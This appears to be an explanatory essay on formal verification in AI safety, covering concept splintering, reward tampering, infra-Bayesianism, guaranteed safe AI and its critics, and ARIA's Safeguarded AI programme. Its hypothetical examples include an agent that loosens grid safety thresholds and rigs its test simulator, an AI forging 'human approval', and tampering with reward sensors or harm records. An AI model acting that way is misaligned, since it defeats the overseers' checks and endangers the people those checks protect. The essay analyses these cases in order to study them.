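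A rule that is clear under one gas law can become ambiguous under a more accurate one. The ideal gas law predicts a pressure of 24.9 bar for one mole (a standard quantity) of any gas in a one-litre bottle at 300 kelvin. The van der Waals equation also accounts for features such as the volume of the molecules, and with textbook constants it gives about 22.4 bar for carbon dioxide and 25.5 bar for helium. If the bottle can withstand 25 bar, a safety rule based on the ideal gas law might allow one mole per bottle. Under the van der Waals equation, that rule could be read as "one mole of any gas" or as "any amount that stays below 25 bar". Both readings allow one mole under the ideal gas law, but under the van der Waals equation only the first allows one mole of helium, which may burst the bottle.

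Moral terms can split into several concepts. Armstrong imagines Homer programming an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honour. Homer's contemporaries may have seen honour as a single thing, but it covered reputation, chastity, vengeance and personal integrity, which now often occur separately. Homer's instruction would not determine which of these the AI should promote. Happiness could split similarly if an AI learned to produce pleasure in people who had no friends, freedom or lasting sense of who they were.

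Armstrong's *“Generalised” models* applies the idea to most of AI safety. For example, it treats wireheading, in which an AI seizes control of its own reward signal, as a case where "high reward" and "desired behaviour" no longer coincide. A theory this broad risks explaining very little. In a 2022 AXRP interview, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he says that the formalism can express any change of ontology but may be too general, and that experiments will have to show whether it is useful.

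### A proof about the old symbols

Suppose a hospital AI's model has a feature called "alive", and in all its data a beating heart and a working brain occur together. Engineers prove that the AI will never take an action that makes "alive" false for a patient. The AI then learns that ventilators can keep a heart beating after the brain has died, and it replaces "alive" with two features, "heartbeat" and "brain activity". The proof still holds for "alive", but the AI now plans with the new features. If it translates "alive" as "heartbeat", it may choose a treatment that destroys a patient's brain but keeps the heart beating.

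The engineers could restore the guarantee with one more premise:

for every action a, if the new model labels a harmless, then a is harmless in the sense people meant

Neither the old proof nor evidence that the new model predicts well establishes this premise. A monitor that compares the model's predictions with observations at run time would show that the hospital AI had improved.

The meaning of "the human" in a theorem about an off switch can change in the same way. Suppose the AI's first model treats the person at the console and the messages from the console as one thing. If a later model separates them, an AI that must wait for "the human's approval" could meet that condition with a message it wrote itself. In the Needham–Schroeder protocol, people came to apply the word "principal" to strangers whom the proof did not cover. Here the AI changes the term's meaning while it is running,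 perhaps without anyone noticing that the proof needs rechecking. Developers could forbid the AI to change its model, but then it could not represent anything its programmers had not foreseen, including new dangers.

### Why a harder search makes a small error worse

It may seem that a translation that is nearly always right should be good enough. Suppose an AI has 10,000 possible actions, and that its new model wrongly labels 10 harmful ones as harmless. An action chosen at random is one of those 10 only 0.1% of the time. But the AI looks for the action with the highest score. If the 10 mislabelled actions happen to score highest, the danger depends on how many actions it compares:

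| Actions compared | Chance of choosing a mislabelled one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 65% |
| 10,000 | 100% |

If the scores were unrelated to the errors, the chance would stay at 0.1% however hard the AI searched. In an intermediate case, where scores follow a bell curve and the mislabelled actions score two standard deviations higher on average, a search through all 10,000 goes wrong about 30% of the time, rising to about 85% at three standard deviations. Some connection between scores and errors is likely, because rules against harm exclude many shortcuts, and a mislabelled action is a shortcut that the rules no longer exclude. Random testing is unlikely to reveal the errors, since a sample of 100 actions has only a 10% chance of including any of the 10 mislabelled ones.

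In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) describe a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. It is rewarded for keeping outages low and for passing simulated safety tests. An agent acting at random would hardly ever get a change accepted, but a capable one discovers that most outages are protective shutdowns. It loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. After these changes, a low number of outages indicates that the grid is unprotected rather than healthy.

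Marklund and colleagues prove that a fixed reward has to contain a minimum amount of information about what people want if a highly capable AI is to perform above a safety threshold V:

information ≥ (1/p) × D(V, v)

Here p is a capable AI's best average chance of bringing about any one outcome. The number v is close to what people would get, on average, from an AI that pursued an unrelated goal. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart V and v are when treated as probabilities. They suggest that the requirement could reach millions or billions of terabytes.

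With V = 0.5, v = 0.01 and p at one in a billion, the formula gives a much smaller figure, about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. With the same p, reaching even one terabyte would require v to be so small that safe outcomes were extraordinarily rare. The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an AI can't learn about one from another. A second version lets outcomes share a value within known groups, but still allows no learning between groups. The theorem therefore supports the claim that capability can turn a harmless error into a disaster, but it does not show how much information would prevent the disaster.

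Marklund and colleagues also prove that some limited amount of optimisation does better than none, even with a poor reward. This is a reason to limit how hard an AI optimises, though the proof does not show where to set the limit.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that an AI can be severely misaligned if it even slightly values something useful as an end in itself. This can happen when the AI can reach high-reward states only occasionally but can often visit a useful state that brings little reward. For instance, a delivery robot that came to value charging its battery might stay at the charger.

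### Defining rewards on sensor readings

Koen Holtman, who has written about the design of safe AI agents, thinks that Armstrong's idea covers two different events, a change in an AI's surroundings and a change in its model. A classifier that has seen only black cats and white dogs, and has learned to tell them apart by colour, will get a white cat wrong even though its model hasn't changed. Holtman would reserve the word "splintering" mainly for changes that a learning system makes to its own model. The white cat makes a domain assumption false, like the express train at the railway crossing, whereas a change of model causes a drift of meaning.

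Armstrong told the AXRP podcast that such cases lie on a continuum, from a car in a new colour to a new theory of physics, and he has suggested that remedies for one may help with the other. Holtman accepts this for an AI that has already gone wrong, since people can switch it off in either case. Prevention differs, because developers can guard against new surroundings by controlling where the AI works, but must change how it learns to guard against drift in meaning.

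To prevent drift, Holtman defines rewards only with terms that every future model must keep, namely physical sensor readings and motor commands. His *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) requires the AI's model to predict the readings correctly for every state and action, including those the AI has never tried. A model that had memorised past data would fit that data perfectly and still fail this requirement. Preferring simple models usually helps, but does not prove that the requirement holds.

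The drawback is that the AI then optimizes the readings. In Holtman's example, a sensor counts paperclips and sends the number to the AI's computer. The AI can raise the number by making paperclips, but also by tampering with the sensor or the computer. If tampering could set the count to 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, even a 1% chance of success would give it a higher expected reward than any amount of paperclip-making. Holtman therefore caps the reward, for instance at 5,000 paperclips per step. If making paperclips yields 4,000 and failed tampering yields nothing, tampering has the higher expected reward only when its chance of success is above 80%, which a capable AI might well reach.

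De Blanc had already rejected goals defined only by what an AI perceives, because people care about the world and a reward signal is only a proxy for it. Holtman's approach stops the drift, since "the number in the register" means the same thing in every model, but it misformalises the goal, because people wanted paperclips rather than a number in a register. The braking logic of the A320 at Warsaw also used only sensor readings. The definitions of those readings never changed, but the readings still failed to show that the aircraft was on the runway.

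### Acting cautiously when a concept splits

Armstrong prefers to let the AI notice the split and deal with it, an approach he calls *concept extrapolation*. In one of his test cases, an AI learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written across the picture, and pictures of unsmiling people with the word "sad". It then finds pictures in which the face and the word don't match. The AI should generate both readings of its goal and either ask people which they meant or find a plan that does well under both.

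One cautious rule that Armstrong uses as an example is to add the logarithms of the two rewards. Suppose the AI has 100 units of resources, and that each unit can produce either one happy person or 1,000 videos of happy people. An AI that added the rewards themselves would make only videos. If it spends x units on people, the logarithmic rule gives

log(x) + log(1,000 × (100 − x))

which is highest at x = 50. Half the resources go to videos that nobody wanted, but the other half still go to people. The efficiency of making videos has no effect on the split, because inside a logarithm it only adds a constant.

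The rule doesn't work for readings that directly oppose each other. Daniel Filan, the AXRP interviewer, gives the example of a person who wants a high bank balance. This could mean that they always want it high, or that they want it high until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and low after that. Both readings fit all the evidence from before that moment, but no balance satisfies both afterwards. Armstrong replies that an AI should ignore a sudden reversal unless people's behaviour gives evidence of it, and that the logarithmic rule is a placeholder for a better method. His reply is sensible, but it relies on a judgement about which differences matter, and that judgement also has to carry over to the AI's new model.

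Caution also depends on the intended reading being among the AI's candidates and on the AI detecting the split. Holtman doubts that any measure of uncertainty can catch every dangerous case. Asking people has limits too. A person can choose between a face and a word, but may not understand a question about a concept that has no human term. Armstrong says in the AXRP interview that no theory shows that concept extrapolation must succeed or that it must fail.

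### Concepts that provably carry over

Some concepts do survive a change of model, and Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when this is certain. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Take two separate parts of the gas:

- *Redundancy*: either part alone is enough to work out the temperature.
- *Mediation*: once the temperature is known, one part gives no further information about the other.

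If any other model makes the same predictions about the two parts, and its concepts fully explain how they are related, those concepts must account for everything the parts have in common. This includes the temperature, since it can be worked out from either part alone. The temperature can therefore be calculated from the other model's concepts.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker conditions would give this certainty, and that the result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately. De Blanc's AI could therefore keep its temperature goal after switching to quantum physics, provided both theories make the same predictions about the gas. The theorem shows only that the calculation exists, so someone would still have to find it.

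The conditions exclude many of the terms people care about most. Honour, for example, fails the redundancy condition because a person's integrity cannot be inferred from their reputation. Whether "harm" or "human" would pass is unclear. It may also be hard to get the old and new models to agree on predictions, because AIs usually adopt a new model when its predictions are different and better. The theorem requires agreement only about the observations that define the concept.

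### Infra-Bayesianism

A standard Bayesian AI assigns probabilities to a list of hypotheses about the world and updates them as evidence arrives. Its strongest guarantees assume that one hypothesis on the list is true. No real AI can satisfy this, because the world includes the AI itself and is far more complicated than any model that fits in a computer. In 2020 Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator who writes as Diffractor introduced *infra-Bayesianism*, which replaces this assumption with a weaker one.

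A hypothesis in infra-Bayesianism can be a whole set of probability distributions. The AI does not assign probabilities to the distributions in the set, and chooses the policy with the best worst case. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two levers. The first pays out with a probability somewhere between 30% and 70%, and the second between 40% and 80%. The AI pulls the second because its chance of paying out is at least 40%. A hypothesis can therefore be true and still leave much unspecified. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes hypotheses that predict the effects of one recommended action and make no prediction about any other.

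The main theorems limit *regret*, the total reward an AI loses while learning. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves that expected regret over N rounds grows roughly as √N, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. However, *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) measures regret against the worst-case value of the true hypothesis, and notes that this is an easier standard than the best choice in hindsight. If the AI knows only that a lever pays out between 0% and 100% of the time, the theorem guarantees nothing useful. The guarantee also requires the world to lie inside one of the sets. If the second lever in fact pays out 10% of the time, the promised 40% no longer holds.

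Aryal and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind for simple problems, and tested it on two levers that pay out 30% and 70% of the time. In "risky" worlds, the better lever also carries a small chance of losing 1,000 points:

| Worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
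| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided disaster without anyone having to estimate how common the risky worlds were. In the mostly safe worlds, its caution led to a regret of 39.6, as much as an agent loses by pulling the worse lever 99 times. The experiment is weaker evidence than it seems that the agent can cope with a world none of its hypotheses describes, because every agent had the risky world among its hypotheses. The Bayesian agent that failed had given the true hypothesis too low a probability.

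Infra-Bayesianism deals with what the AI believes but does not specify what its goals refer to. In the version Aryal and colleagues implement, the reward is a function of the AI's actions and observations, so an AI with Holtman's paperclip counter could still prefer to tamper with the counter. Kosoy has proposed an extension, infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which goals refer to the computations the universe is running. Users of this extension would still have to specify which computations count as a person or as harm.

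## Guaranteed safe AI: proofs about the physical world

To prove that an AI will not harm people, someone has to describe the world it acts in and define harm. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, turned this into a general framework. The paper's 17 authors include Stuart Russell, Steve Omohundro and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. They call a system *guaranteed safe* if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that combines three parts:

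- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* shows how far the AI, or one of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model.

In Zave and Jackson's scheme, the world model supplies the domain assumptions, W. The safety specification, despite its name, is a requirement, R, because it concerns the world outside the machine.

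### A world model that may be wrong

The verifier can prove that the probability of harm is below some limit instead of proving that harm is impossible. It can also produce an estimate that approaches a correct limit as it does more computation. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would give if they worked. For world models, the ranking rises from no model, through machine-learned models that experts audit, to models that provably agree with the laws of physics.

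"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" expresses doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. The world model can therefore list actions a person might take, without probabilities, and the verifier has to check every one.

The framework also allows for a model that is sometimes wrong. Suppose that it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least

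(1 − ε)ⁿ

Over 1,000 steps, this is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. ε also has to hold for the actions the AI chooses, and an intensive search can favour actions whose effects the model predicts wrongly.

Some people object that the world is too complex for any adequate model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This second argument is weaker, because a dangerous AI needs a model that is good enough for one plan to work, whereas the verifier's model has to be right about every action the verifier approves.

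### The claim that proof is the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, had already made stronger claims. Their subtitle calls such systems "the only path to controllable AGI", where AGI means an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. They propose machines that refuse to act without a proof:

- *Proof-carrying code* is a program that comes with a proof that it meets its specification.
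- *Provably compliant hardware* runs only programs of this kind.
- A *provable contract* is secure hardware that checks whether an action meets a specification before a drone, factory or laboratory instrument can carry it out.

A powerful AI could write both the program and the proof, while people kept control of the proof checker. The checker can be very small; Tegmark and Omohundro cite one with 300 lines of Python. They reason that even a superintelligent AI "can't do what is provably impossible", and that people could therefore safely use the work of an AI they do not trust.

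A proof shows only that something is impossible in a model. The RowHammer attack does something provably impossible in any model where memory is reliable. Tegmark and Omohundro want to close such gaps with more proofs, including proofs that a device will detect every physically possible attack. Those proofs would need a complete description of the attacks that physics allows.

"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" supports the word "only" with Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that a claim has a proof if it is true in every situation that satisfies the axioms. The paper infers that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. This is valid for a computer with a finite number of states and a complete description, because in principle someone could check every state. But even 300 bits of memory have about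 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, so a proof may exist that nobody can find. For a physical device, if no proof exists, the property fails in some world that fits the axioms, but that world may not be the real one. The theorem also doesn't rule out a proof whose axioms are false of the real device.

### A lock on a DNA synthesiser

Both papers use the example of machines that make DNA to order. Tegmark and Omohundro describe terrorists who use an AI to design a virus, a hired laboratory to make its DNA and drones to spread it. Under Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, the design software, the computer chips, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would all operate only if given proofs of safety. In Dalrymple and colleagues' version, an AI verifies that the risk from each sequence is below a conservative limit.

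Suppose that a laboratory sets this limit at one in a million per order. The guarantee then depends on at least seven assumptions:

| Part | Assumption | What could happen if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| World model | The calculated risk is never below the real one | The machine makes a new kind of virus that the model rates as harmless |
| World model | The model covers whatever customers might combine with the sequence | Someone joins two harmless fragments into a dangerous one |
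| Specification | "Harm" covers everything that people want to prevent | A crop disease passes because it does not infect humans |
| Specification | The limit is low enough for the total number of orders | 100,000 orders carry a combined risk of up to 10% |
| Verifier | The checker accepts only valid proofs | A false proof unlocks the machine |
| Hardware | The machine makes exactly the sequence that the verifier approved | A customer tampers with the machine after the check |
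| Surroundings | Nobody has a synthesiser without the lock | Terrorists use an older machine |

Mathematics can prove that the checker is sound and help verify the hardware's logic. The other assumptions need evidence from biology, engineering and the enforcement of rules. The first assumption is the hardest to establish. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

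Omohundro later described a simpler lock, in which the machine would make only sequences on a list of permitted ones kept by a biosafety board. He wrote that he and Tegmark had never proposed an automatic system for deciding which DNA is safe. That claim is hard to reconcile with their statement that design software would produce only designs that were "provably safe for humans", or with the 2024 example, which appears in a paper he co-wrote.

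The list is still an improvement, because the proof no longer rests on a model of disease, which was a weak assumption. Comparing a sequence with a list is a simple task for a program, and engineers could plausibly verify that program. But the theorem now establishes only that the machine makes nothing outside the list, so the safety guarantee also relies on the board's unproven judgement that the list is safe. Researchers would also have to wait for the board to approve each new sequence.

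### A Bayesian bound on harm

A verifier that predicts risk needs a conservative limit. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives one without assuming that anyone knows which theory of the world is true. Its Bayesian system starts with a list of theories and gives each a *prior*, its probability before any evidence, then updates this to a *posterior* as data arrive.

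Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. An average of the members' estimates could drown out a correct warning from a minority, so the system uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it. For example, take three theories about a proposed action:

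| Theory | Posterior | Chance that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 60% |

The average chance of harm is 0.87%, so a system that accepts risks below 1% would allow the action. With α at 0.4%, theory C stays on the list, so the cautious system estimates the risk at 60% and blocks the action.

The theorem shows when this caution is enough. Let p be the prior of the true theory, and let δ be a small number such as 5%. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ × p. The proof uses the quantity 1/posterior, which does not grow on average when the theory is true. It therefore has at most a probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. If α is less than δ × p, the true theory stays on the list, and so

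true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm given by any theory on the list

In the example, α is small enough if the true theory had a prior of 10%, since 5% of 10% is 0.5%.

The result requires p to be greater than zero. If the designers left out the true theory, or gave it a prior of zero, no evidence can raise its posterior, and the system may allow a disaster. Infra-Bayesian guarantees similarly require the world to lie inside one of the AI's sets of hypotheses.

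To choose α, designers also have to know roughly how small p might be. They could include a vast range of theories by halving the prior for every extra bit in a theory's description. But a theory of 1,000 bits would then have a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and α would have to be smaller still. The list would probably include some theory that predicts harm from almost any action, so the system would block almost everything.

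Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a simulated game with ten possible actions, in which too high a reward causes an explosion. The system started with equal priors on 1,024 theories, one of which was always true, so the experiment satisfied the main condition by design. When α was close to zero, the system blocked almost every action. When α was close to 1, it usually underestimated the risk of the dangerous actions. At values in between, it did about as well as a system that averaged the theories. The theorem requires α to be below about 0.00005 when δ is 5%, so the guarantee applied only where the system blocked almost every action.

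They also consider what happens if the AI can tamper with the records of harm. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the records show harm. Both fit the data equally well while the records are accurate. If the AI falsifies the records, the new data fit the second theory better, and the meaning of "harm" shifts from real harm to recorded harm. A small enough α keeps both theories on the list until the AI tampers, so the system can block the first attempt if tampering counts as harm under the first theory.

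Calculating the posteriors exactly also takes far too much computation for realistic lists. Bengio and colleagues suggest estimating them with a neural network, but then the AI that proposes actions might learn to exploit the network's mistakes.

### Dickson's objections

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, August 2024) gives five reasons for doubting such proposals. Its main example is NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used the verification tool PropCheck to show that the rover's onboard software had no design errors for any permitted input. The proof did not cover the landing, or even a short circuit in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis of Mars missions that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure to software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only to about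 40%.

The rover illustrates his first objection, that proofs are about symbols, not the world. Self-driving cars use formal methods too, but they rely on uncertain sensors and rough models, and no manufacturer can prove that its cars will never crash.

His second objection is that the most serious threats are too complicated to model. He argues that precisely predicting what a new virus would do requires simulating the human body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. To determine whether a chatbot's answer will spread misinformation, a model would have to predict who might repeat the answer, and where.

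Omohundro replied that physicists already have a complete theory of everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers have reliable simplified models based on it. Another reader doubted that anyone could use quantum field theory to predict how water freezes under pressure without having seen it freeze. Omohundro can be right about the laws and still not have a usable model, because it's possible to know a law without being able to calculate its consequences. But Dickson also assumes that the model must be precise. A conservative model could reject any sequence that resembles a known virus, although it would also reject some useful sequences and might miss a new kind of virus.

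The third objection is that even a perfect simulation needs data about initial conditions. Google's map of one cubic millimetre of human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes, and at that rate a whole brain would need a million times as much. Dalrymple and colleagues mention the problem in a footnote and suggest estimating the missing facts from observations while allowing for uncertainty.

Fourth, Dickson expects AI's help to come too late. Human experts have already spent millions of hours on these models, so he doubts that human-level AI would quickly complete them, and waiting for a superintelligent one would defeat the purpose. AI systems have since become extremely good at writing proofs, as the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows. This removes one obstacle, as Tegmark and Omohundro expected, but Dickson's objection was mainly about modelling and data.

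A person with a valid proof about a DNA synthesiser still has to know that the machine in the room is the one the proof describes. Dickson thinks this would take continuous physical inspection. The user of a chatbot on a distant server cannot inspect anything. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that tamper-detecting chips and cryptographic signatures will verify a device's identity, but people would then have to trust how those chips are designed and made.

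### Hatfield-Dodds's objections and the gatekeeper

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool for testing software, and supports formal verification as one method among several. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he criticises three arguments for relying on it to make AI safe.

He first argues that nobody can usefully verify the parameters of a large neural network, and that results which treat floating-point numbers as real numbers are irrelevant to the running system. Omohundro agrees that verifying large language models directly is unlikely to be practical. His alternative is a *gatekeeper*, a small program between the AI and the world. The AI can be arbitrarily complicated, but the gatekeeper lets an action through only if it comes with a valid proof that the action meets the specification. This is a good answer because it avoids the size limits of neural-network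 verifiers, but the gatekeeper can only check actions whose effects somebody has modelled.

Hatfield-Dodds argues that using a world model has "just moved [the problem] around a bit", since developers now have to show that the model matches reality. He would rather they list possible threats and explain why each would or would not be a problem. Omohundro answers that engineers can design devices to simplify the problem. A proof about the software is enough if an attacker can reach a device only through its digital connections, but the proof also needs a model of the hardware if the attacker can touch the device.

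A reader of Dickson's post pointed out a limit to this answer. Proving that a program resists attack requires a description of the program and what attackers can send it, but proving that it won't damage anything else requires a description of everything it might affect, including undiscovered bugs in other people's servers. Design can therefore help much more with protecting a power station than with preventing an AI agent with internet access from causing damage.

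The third argument he criticises is that developers could build verified tools instead of general AI. He thinks ordinary software cannot match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He also considers the plan unstable, because a user can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer.

Omohundro replies that developers can keep machine learning as long as gatekeepers control what it does. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes using neural networks to write verified programs, and reports success rates of 82% in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. These figures are for tasks that come with a formal specification, so they do not show that a verified program can replace a network at recognising faces or giving advice.

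Gatekeepers also don't constrain an AI that runs elsewhere. In the discussion of Dickson's post, a reader suggested that a hostile AI could build its own hidden factories. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem. His long-term design would require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the period before that is in place to be the most dangerous.

### Certainty or a bound

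Dickson wrote that most defenders of guaranteed safe AI believe in proofs that "effectively guarantee failure rates of 0%". Martinez Suñe replied that this is unfair to Dalrymple and colleagues, because their specifications can include probabilities of harm. Another commenter thought that Dickson's criticism of Tegmark and Omohundro's more extreme claims was reasonable, if uncharitable, but that it did not engage with the 2024 framework. So there are two claims to assess:

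- *Certainty*: the system will never cause a given kind of harm.
- *A bound*: if the real world is one of the possibilities that the model allows, the probability of harm is below a stated limit.

The objections affect them differently:

| Objection | Effect on certainty | Effect on a bound |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs are about symbols | Rules it out for physical outcomes | Little, because the bound already depends on a model |
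| Threats are too complex to model | Rules it out for most of them | Serious if a conservative model would block nearly every useful action |
| Data about the starting state are missing | Rules it out where the outcome depends on them | Wide ranges can replace exact data, but they block more actions |
| AI will help too late | Delays it | Smaller where a simple model is enough |
| The proof may describe another machine | Serious | Equally serious |
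| Networks are too large to verify | Small with a gatekeeper | Small with a gatekeeper |
| A world model only moves the problem | Rules it out unless the model is certain | The bound is only as good as the evidence for the model |
| Verified tools will lose to general AI | Makes adoption less likely | Makes adoption less likely |

These objections rule out certainty about physical outcomes, but not the bound. The bound's value depends on finding a model conservative enough to include the real world and narrow enough to permit useful work.

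*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an early 2025 post by Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, defends that possibility. The defence relies on *sound overapproximations*, models that allow everything the real world might do and possibly more. At the railway crossing, engineers who did not know the trains' speeds could assume a maximum of 50 metres per second and put the sensor 500 metres away. The gate would close earlier than necessary for most trains, but the proof would cover the express.

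In the discussion of the post, one critic called the claim that useful overapproximations are feasible "risible". Another asked how anyone would produce one for human psychology, since the post recommends the approach for AIs that might be able to manipulate people. This is hard because nobody knows the limit of what a persuasive message could make a person do, whereas trains have a top speed. If the model allowed for every possible reaction, the AI could not be permitted to send any message.

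Dalrymple and colleagues also want to monitor the AI while it runs. If observations contradict the world model, a simpler backup system takes over and brings everything to a safe state. The critic who used the word "risible" thought monitoring was an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. That would be a good argument against a claim of certainty, but a bound depends on the world model being right, so it is sensible to check the model when using the bound.

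*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* similarly argues that even when a program is proved to meet its specification, attackers can still exploit differences between the specification and the world. It therefore treats verification as one layer of defence among several, and says that earlier position papers caused problems by suggesting otherwise.

### ARIA's change of course

The largest test of the framework is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme originally directed by David Dalrymple at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The first plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

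In November 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected, so he thought many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive anyway. ARIA decided instead to expand the mathematical toolkit from controlling physical systems to other uses, including verifying software and hardware. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

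In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann, who had become the programme's director, writes that the programme moved £18 million from machine learning to the toolkit. Ammann also writes that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, so the programme would now concentrate on making society more resilient.

Neither reason implies that the original approach failed. But the programme now begins with cybersecurity, where a world model is easiest to justify and the HACMS helicopter is a precedent. The examples of later applications include medical devices, power grids and climate models, but not DNA screening.

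In the thesis, Ammann accepts much of what the critics said about assumptions. Ammann expects AI to produce proofs on a far larger scale, and writes that the trust base then "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme is therefore developing tools to help people examine these, for example by searching for edge cases and hidden assumptions. Ammann also notes that people who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe that it is about the system in question. Dickson made the same point about the DNA synthesiser.

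Another planned tool would check at run time whether observations fit the mathematical model. At the railway crossing, a reading of 30 metres per second would show that the proof no longer applied, and a signal could stop the train before it reached the gate. Such a check works best when the model's errors appear before they do damage. If a DNA synthesiser made a virus that the model rated as harmless, an outbreak might be the first observation to contradict the model.

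## Whether formal alignment methods are more reliable than informal ones

Developers have to decide how far to trust a proof before an outbreak can show whether the world model behind it was right. The informal alternatives are testing the system, consulting experts, and arguing in ordinary language about how it works.

### What a checked proof does better

One argument for formal proof is that it does not become less reliable as it gets longer. In a 2005 comment quoted in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that ten thousand steps of proof are as reliable as ten, provided the underlying logic is consistent. If each step of an informal argument is 99% likely to be right and mistakes are independent, the argument is sound 90% of the time with ten steps, 37% with a hundred, and practically never with ten thousand.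 In a checked proof, the same kernel examines every step, so extra length adds no new source of error. A kernel bug can still invalidate a proof of any length, as it did in the Collatz case. The advantage is also limited to deduction, because a longer proof about a physical system often needs more assumptions.

A formal proof forces people to declare their premises. Anyone reading the 1989 proof of the Needham–Schroeder protocol could see that it excluded dishonest participants. A company's statement that its experts consider an AI model safe gives critics much less to examine. But people can declare only what they thought to include in the formal model. The WPA2 proof, for example, did not mention installing a key.

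A proof covers every case that fits its assumptions, including inputs an adversary would choose. A program that fails on one input in a million has a 99.7% chance of passing 3,000 random tests, but an attacker, or an AI searching hard for high-scoring actions, may still find the input that fails.

*Failure might imply existential catastrophe* suggests that perhaps only formal or nearly formal arguments can meet the demands of existential safety, such as holding up in situations far from the training data. It adds that theorems meet these demands only if their preconditions describe the real world well, "a non trivial assumption". In the discussion of *a brief case for theorems*, a sceptical reader doubts that theorems help much in any field of security, citing examples that include crash tests, home security, computer security and the protocols behind cryptocurrencies. The reply is that the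 last two do rely on proofs. The work on TLS 1.3 supports this reply for computer security. Both fields deal mostly with digital objects, which people can describe far more completely than a car crash or a burglar.

### MIRI's examples from cryptography

MIRI argued in 2013 that proofs increase confidence but never make it complete. Its examples come from cryptography, where "provably secure" has long been a selling point. In 1979 Michael Rabin published an encryption system with a proof that anyone who could break it could also factor a large number n, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a message, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by n. The recipient decrypts it by using the primes to find a square root modulo n.

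The proof assumes that factoring is hard, which nobody has proved. Its attacker model was also too weak. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that the system becomes much easier to break if an attacker can trick the owner into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice. A toy version with n = 77 shows why:

1. The attacker picks 10 and squares it. Dividing 100 by 77 leaves 23, so the attacker sends 23.
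2. The owner's program looks for a number whose square leaves 23. There are four (10, 32, 45 and 67), and it can't tell which one the attacker started from. It returns 45.
3. The attacker subtracts 10 from 45 to get 35. The largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, which is one of the secret primes.

If the program had returned 10 or 67, the attacker would have learned nothing and could have tried again. These steps are also the core of the security proof, which shows that anyone who can find such square roots can factor n. In the proof, an attacker would have to invent a way to find them, but here the owner supplies one.

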